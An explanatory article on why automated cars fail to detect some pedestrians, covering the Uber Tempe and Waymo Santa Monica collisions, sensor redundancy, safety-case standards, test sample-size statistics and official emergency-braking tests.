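The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and its LiDAR detected her 0.4 seconds later, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It could not calculate her speed from a single position, so it treated her as stationary although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

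Even when a classification lasted long enough for the system to build up a new record, the wrong class led to the wrong prediction. The system assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane, so it expected the pedestrian to continue along the next lane rather than cross into the car's.

These errors left the car too little time to stop. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and Uber had limited both the strength of automatic braking, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking force could build up. The car therefore needed about 42 metres to stop. It had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, but the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

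The system then did nothing for one more second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, and it expected the employee to take over. After the delay, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. Its design did not allow full braking to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB named the Uber employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The employee had been looking down toward a phone until about a second before impact, and an attentive person would probably have had time to react. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of the people in its cars among the contributing factors. The classification error was only one of several failures that led to the collision.

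It is also unclear whether this was a rare subclass in the usual sense. A person pushing a bicycle has features of two classes, which may be why the system kept changing its classification. But the NTSB attributes the failure to the design, which did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. More training images of people with bicycles might have made the classification more stable, but they would not have changed that design or stopped the system from discarding its records.

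Uber's other test cars of this model used the same system, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Those drives are little evidence of how the system would handle a combination of circumstances that may never have come up on them. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake fully even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new software would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

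### The collision in Santa Monica, 2026

A driverless car can hit a child for reasons other than failing to recognise one. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). The child had minor injuries.

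Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as the child emerged from behind the stopped vehicle, and that it braked to under 6 mph before contact. If so, the collision did not result from a missed detection. No detector, however well it recognises children, can detect one who is hidden from every sensor.

That account is plausible, but the outcome alone can't confirm it. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres and stopping takes about 4.1. The car therefore needed only another half metre to stop, a distance it covered in 0.07 seconds at 17 mph. A delay of a single frame in detecting the child could have turned a near miss into a collision. Only the car's records can show whether there was such a delay, and the NTSB had not determined the cause when it released its account in March.

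The car's speed is a separate matter. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation and noted that the collision happened during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might expect a child to run out there. At 10 mph, the same braking would have stopped the car in about 1.4 metres. A rule to slow down beside anything that could hide a child protects every child equally, whatever they wear, because it does not depend on recognising them. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car performed exactly as planned, in which case any improvement would have to come from changing the plan.

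### What more sensors and simple obstacle detection can add

The case for using several types of sensor is strongest when any one of them can make the car brake. Suppose two sensors make independent errors, and each misses 10% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty scenes.

| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either sensor is enough | 1% | 2% |
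| Both sensors must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

A second sensor makes misses rarer only if the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle. If the car waits for both to agree, it misses more obstacles than with one sensor. Real systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways but face the same choice. Radar alone is a poor basis for braking hard because it can detect an object at the roadside without showing whether it is a bin or a child. According to TCS, the Swiss touring club, the car needs its camera and stored patterns to tell them apart. If the car brakes only after the camera has recognised a person, radar can't compensate for the camera's misses. This may be why some cars with radar failed the clothing tests, although neither IIHS nor ADAC established it.

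The Uber car had LiDAR, radar and cameras, but all of them fed a single process of classification and prediction, so an error there cancelled the benefit of having three kinds of sensor. The car, a Volvo, also had a factory emergency braking system that could apply the brakes separately and would have been a more independent safeguard. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

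Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, it is good evidence that a second system would have had time to act, but weaker evidence that Volvo's would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while Uber's own system was driving.

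Another safeguard is to detect obstacles without classifying them. The car should not drive into anything solid in its path, whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or a fallen crate. A person in reflective workwear is solid and about as tall as any other adult, so there is no obvious reason why a program that detects only solid objects would miss them. The fixed rules in Aslam and colleagues' backup software partly provide this safeguard, but they still assign LiDAR shapes to classes.

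In Tempe, the car's LiDAR registered an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact, but the system treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. To prevent the crash, the system would have had to track the object's movement as well as detect it, regardless of its class. The pedestrian's positions over a second or so would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane.

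Braking for every unidentified object also produces false alarms, for instance when a plastic bag blows across the road, and Uber introduced its one-second delay to avoid such alarms. A car can make false alarms less disruptive by slowing gently for a distant unknown object and braking hard only if it stays in the way. But position and movement do little to distinguish a child standing motionless at the kerb from a bin, so the car has to recognise the child to be ready to stop.

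## What evidence a safety case needs

A carmaker that has tested its detector on children, wheelchair users and road workers still has to explain why the results are good enough for public roads. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at crossings". The carmaker divides this into narrower claims until it can support each one with evidence, such as a test result or a check of the training data.

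Rare subclasses can undermine a safety case in two ways. Developers may have too few examples of a listed subclass to support a claim about it. They may also leave a subclass off the list, in which case the safety case contains no claim about it and a reader may not notice the omission.

### What the standards require

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that overlooks a road worker may have neither. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its abilities fall short. A circumstance that exposes such a limit is called a "triggering condition". If a car doesn't brake for people wearing reflective strips, the strips are the triggering condition.

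ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safer and search for unknown ones. If a car fails to brake for reflective strips and nobody has tested this, the scenario is hazardous and unknown. Once a braking test reveals the failure, the scenario is known, and a software update may then make it safe.

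Two other documents cover AI and autonomy in more detail. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including how developers set safety requirements for a model and its data. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product and lists many hazards developers must consider.

None of these standards sets a maximum miss rate for road workers or any other group of pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) points out that ISO 21448 lets each organisation decide how to collect its evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

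*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, offers a more detailed method, with templates for the argument and a process for gathering the evidence. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Paterson and Calinescu, who proposed the commonality score, co-wrote the guidance. Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to write a safety case for a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator.

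According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), safety requirements in AMLAS always concern a model's performance and robustness. A requirement about a subclass can concern either one. For example, a maximum miss rate for children is a performance requirement, while a requirement that the detector work for all kinds of clothing concerns robustness.

### From a hazard to a data requirement

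Gauerhof and colleagues worked through such an argument for a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They used an earlier version of the York method, based on the argument templates that Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020) published. The car drives in daylight on British roads in variable weather, and pedestrians cross only at the crossing. The hazard is that the car fails to stop for one of them.

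| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Stop if a pedestrian is crossing |
| Detector | From 50 metres away, identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it |
| Detector | Miss no person in more than one frame in five |
| Detector | Place each person within 50 cm of their true position |
| Detector | Do all this in every situation within the design conditions, and despite specified component failures |
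| Data | Include a sufficient range of the pedestrians who use British crossings, distances and degrees of concealment |
| Data | Label every pedestrian, with a box that contains the whole body and is at most 10% too large |
| Data | Represent every relevant class and feature comparably |

Each requirement follows from one above it. For example, the boxes must contain the whole body so that a tester can check whether the detector placed the person within 50 cm. An assessor can therefore trace a gap in the data, such as a lack of people in waterproofs, to the car's failure to stop.

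The limit of one missed frame in five applies to each person, so it is much stricter than an average miss rate of 20%.

The 50-metre requirement appears to rest on a miscalculation. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that a car at 60 km/h loses 20 km/h per second and conclude that it needs about 50 metres to stop. At that rate it would stop in three seconds, but it would travel only 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time if it didn't slow down. The extra 25 metres leave 1.5 seconds for detecting the person and starting to brake, so the error makes the requirement more cautious. It also makes detection harder, because a person at 50 metres looks half as tall as at 25.

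They then checked JAAD, a public collection of street videos, against the requirements. It lacked umbrellas, waterproof jackets, people with disabilities, people of different skin colors, anyone running, and fog. None of the videos came from Britain, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. They concluded that the collection was insufficient for this safety case.

They also trained a detector on it and measured miss rates, averaged in the benchmark's usual way.

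| Height in pixels | Nothing hidden | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
| 200–400 | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400–600 | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

The top rows matter most because of the distance requirement. With the CityPersons camera, an adult 50 metres away would be about 84 pixels tall and a child of 1.1 metres about 54. The corresponding miss rates in the table are 20% and 47%. The cameras differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the detector was weakest at the distance where the safety case requires it to work, especially for children.

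Even so, these figures can't show whether the detector passes or fails, because the requirement to identify people at 50 metres doesn't include a maximum miss rate. The data requirements are also vague about quantity, since "sufficient" and "comparable" could mean 50 people in waterproofs or 5,000. A safety case needs numbers for each group when the finished model is verified, which Gauerhof and colleagues left to later work.

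### How many people a test needs

Suppose a detector has a true miss rate p for some group, and testers check it on n members of that group. If the cases are independent, the probability of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector misses none of the n people in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is approximately 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. For 300 people, the bound is about 1%. A detector with a higher true miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of detecting all 300.

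A single miss raises the number of people needed for the same bound.

| Misses | People needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Developers have to choose the size of the test in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding people until the result looks good enough. A good detector can also fail a small test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would detect all 300 people only 22% of the time.

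Finding 300 members of a rare group is the harder part. If the group makes up 0.1% of pedestrians, a random collection has to include about 300,000 people to contain 300 of them on average, and about 330,000 to be 95% sure of containing that many. A random sample of 300 pedestrians would be enough to support a claim about the average miss rate. But if 2% of pedestrians wear reflective workwear, the sample would include only about six of them, and detecting all six would show only that the miss rate for this group is probably below 39%.

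Claims about many groups require even more data. To be 95% sure that 20 groups all have miss rates below 1%, a cautious tester would need to test about 600 people from each group, or 12,000 in total, without a single miss.

Developers can save effort by recruiting members of a group instead of waiting for them to walk past, but the resulting cases are often not independent. Suppose a team films 30 people in workwear and takes ten frames of each. If the detector either finds a person in all ten frames or misses them in all ten, the 300 frames count as only 30 cases, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Thirty people in the same jacket on the same street might count as even fewer. For a safety case, it makes sense to count each encounter once and record whether the detector found the person early enough for the car to stop.

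The test also has to use people the developers have not seen before. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires it to detect all 300 people. If developers try ten equally poor versions and the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

### Estimating what nobody has listed

The rule of three applies only to groups that somebody has thought of. For other groups, developers can use Good–Turing estimation to estimate how often their system will encounter a kind of pedestrian that has not yet appeared in their data.

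Suppose people sort 1,000 randomly recorded pedestrians into kinds.

| Kind | Number seen |
|---|---|
| On foot, nothing unusual | 900 |
| With an umbrella | 50 |
| Pushing a pram | 30 |
| In a wheelchair | 10 |
| On crutches | 4 |
| Six other kinds, such as a person carrying a ladder | 1 each |

The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next pedestrian will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations:

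P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / n = 6 / 1,000 = 0.6%

This works because a person removed at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next pedestrian. That person's kind is missing from the remaining 999 only if it appeared once, and the chance of picking such a person is 6 in 1,000.

About one pedestrian in 170 would therefore be of a kind that the team has never seen. Even if the detector missed all of them, the average miss rate would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points. But the estimate doesn't show which kinds are missing, how many there are or whether the detector fails on them. It is also imprecise here, because the number of kinds seen only once could easily have been three or ten by chance.

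In Feldman's example of long-tailed data, about 17% of 50,000 samples appeared only once, so roughly 17% of new samples would be of a kind absent from the training set. With ten equally large classes, guesses on these samples would be wrong 90% of the time. This gives an error rate of about 15% (90% of 17%), which Feldman reports as the lowest achievable.

The estimate assumes that future pedestrians come from the same mix as the recorded ones. A team that films a thousand people in summer learns little about winter clothing, and a team that drives in only one city can't estimate what it would meet elsewhere. Repeated sightings of the same person also distort the estimate. If one man with a ladder appears in five recordings, people carrying ladders no longer count as a type seen only once, and the estimate falls even though the team has learned nothing new.

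The estimate also depends on who finds and sorts the pedestrians. If the detector selects them, the kinds it always misses never enter the count. The estimate also changes with how finely the sorters divide pedestrians into kinds. If "person carrying a ladder" and the other five single sightings all counted as "person carrying something large", there would be no single sightings and the estimate would be zero. If every pedestrian counted as a separate kind, it would be 100%. A safety case that uses this estimate should therefore state the sorting rules, and the team should fix them before looking at the data.

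Slice discovery can help add groups to the list, but a search that finds no failing group is weak evidence that none exists.

### Official braking tests as a list of subclasses

Government and consumer tests also imply which pedestrians matter, since each uses particular dummies in particular conditions. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets out the government's pedestrian tests (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, text as of August 2026).

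| Dummy | Movement | Car's speed | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Walks across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult | Crosses faster from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult | Stands in the lane, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult | Walks along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |
| Child | Crosses from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |

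The car must not touch the dummy in any of these tests. Testers use low and high beams separately in the dark, and they don't test in rain or fog. "Day" means at least 2,000 lux and "dark" means at most 0.2 lux, so twilight and most lit streets fall between the two. Two of the three lighting levels in the IIHS clothing tests, 10 and 20 lux, are in this gap.

Both dummies follow ISO 19206-2:2018, an international standard that NIST lists among the documents incorporated into the rule. The dummy normally wears a black top and blue trousers. AAA used a dummy in standard non-reflective clothing as the baseline for its tests of high-visibility clothing. The US tests include no reflective clothing, wheelchairs, canes or umbrellas.

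NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024, but it does not yet bind carmakers. Later that year, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian. Most new cars must comply from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving this date to 1 September 2031 (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). The 2029 date stands unless the agency completes the change (Jacob, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, 2026).

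NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light. Carmakers have also challenged the rule in court. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court paused the case in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in spring 2026.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, introduced new tests in January 2026. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes the rating as voluntary, so a car with a poor score can still go on sale. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) specifies adult and child dummies that follow the same ISO standard as the US ones. The child dummy crosses from behind parked cars by day and at night, and in other tests the car turns at a junction. All of these track tests take place in dry weather.

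Carmakers predict how their car will perform at each speed and point of impact, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection of these predictions. The pedestrian checks take up to 50 runs, ten of them with the child. If a run falls short of the prediction, the carmaker can pay for two more, and both must match it. A car that matches its predictions in 80% of runs would pass the check on any one prediction about 93% of the time.

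Unlike the US rule, Euro NCAP gives credit for handling pedestrians of a different "type" or "appearance", which includes color, accessories and shape. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the aim is to reward systems that work outside idealised test conditions. Carmakers submit their own evidence on appearance, which Euro NCAP does not test on the track.

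Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) asks for at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, in which the system classifies such a pedestrian correctly. It also has fields for detection rates, but it sets no minimum rate, and carmakers can leave the fields blank if they consider the figures commercially sensitive. The stated purpose is to judge whether the carmaker made reasonable efforts to validate the system. The carmaker chooses the clips, and even if they were a random sample, three successes would only show that the miss rate is probably below 63%.

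Carmakers also have little incentive to account for appearance, because ignoring it in the tests with crossing pedestrians loses them only 0.05 of the 5 available points, or 1%.

A car tuned to these dummies may therefore do badly with people who look different. ADAC's tests, in which almost all the cars failed on standard reflective workwear, suggest that this already happens. The official tests still have the advantage of covering the whole car, and their standard dummy makes results comparable between laboratories.

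Euro NCAP could keep most of that comparability and still test for rare subclasses, because it already chooses speeds and impact points at random. It could choose clothing and mobility aids the same way, from a published list. If a car failed on one of 20 outfits, and testers picked an outfit at random for each of 50 runs, they would have a 92% chance of picking that outfit at least once. Carmakers would then have a reason to prepare for the whole list, although groups missing from it would not benefit directly.

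### Average harm and added risk

A safety case also has to define "acceptably safe", because automated cars could reduce total deaths while making the road more dangerous for one group. For example, they might halve the risk for most pedestrians but double it for road workers in reflective clothing.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Road workers | 2 | 4 |
| Other pedestrians | 98 | 49 |
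| Total | 100 | 53 |

The argument for accepting these cars is that 47 fewer people die each year and every death counts equally, even if the people saved are hard to identify. If regulators kept the cars off the road until they were safe for road workers, each year of delay would save two workers, but 49 other people would die.

The argument against a target based only on total deaths is that it allows the cars to expose road workers to a new danger so that others can benefit. The workers did not agree to this, and many can't avoid it because their employers require the clothing. Such a target also gives a carmaker little reason to fix the problem. Returning the workers' risk to its old level would lower total deaths by less than 4%, and a small improvement for everyone else would achieve the same reduction.

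How unfair the exchange is depends partly on how long people stay in the group. A road worker is an ordinary pedestrian after work and benefits from the lower risk then. If the worker's hourly risk under human drivers was the same in and out of workwear, the worker is now safer overall as long as they spend less than a third of their time near traffic in workwear. Someone who always uses a wheelchair never gets this benefit, and a child doesn't get it for years.

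A requirement to protect every group is hard to meet because people can divide pedestrians into ever smaller groups, and some group will almost always be worse off than before. Developers could not collect enough cases from the smallest groups to show that those groups are no worse off, so a strict rule might block a car for lack of evidence rather than because the car is dangerous.

Under the US standard, a car that hits the child dummy fails, however well it does with adults. Euro NCAP adds up points, so good results with adults can partly make up for poor ones with the child. Neither approach protects a group that is not tested. NHTSA estimates that the US standard will save at least 360 lives a year, according to the National Law Review, but this total does not show how the benefit is distributed.

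A reasonable compromise would be to require that a system cause less total harm than human drivers and pose no higher risk than they do to any group on a published list. The list could include children, wheelchair users and road workers, and regulators could extend it when tests or collisions reveal another group. Developers would have to keep searching for failures that affect other groups and repair those they find. Some people could still face added risk until somebody notices, but the rule would not hold back a safer car just because nobody can prove that it adds no risk for any group.

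Regulators would need test evidence to enforce such a limit, because collision statistics would reveal a problem too slowly. If an average of two road workers die each year, four or more will die in about one year in seven by chance alone. A real doubling of the risk could therefore go unrecognised for years.
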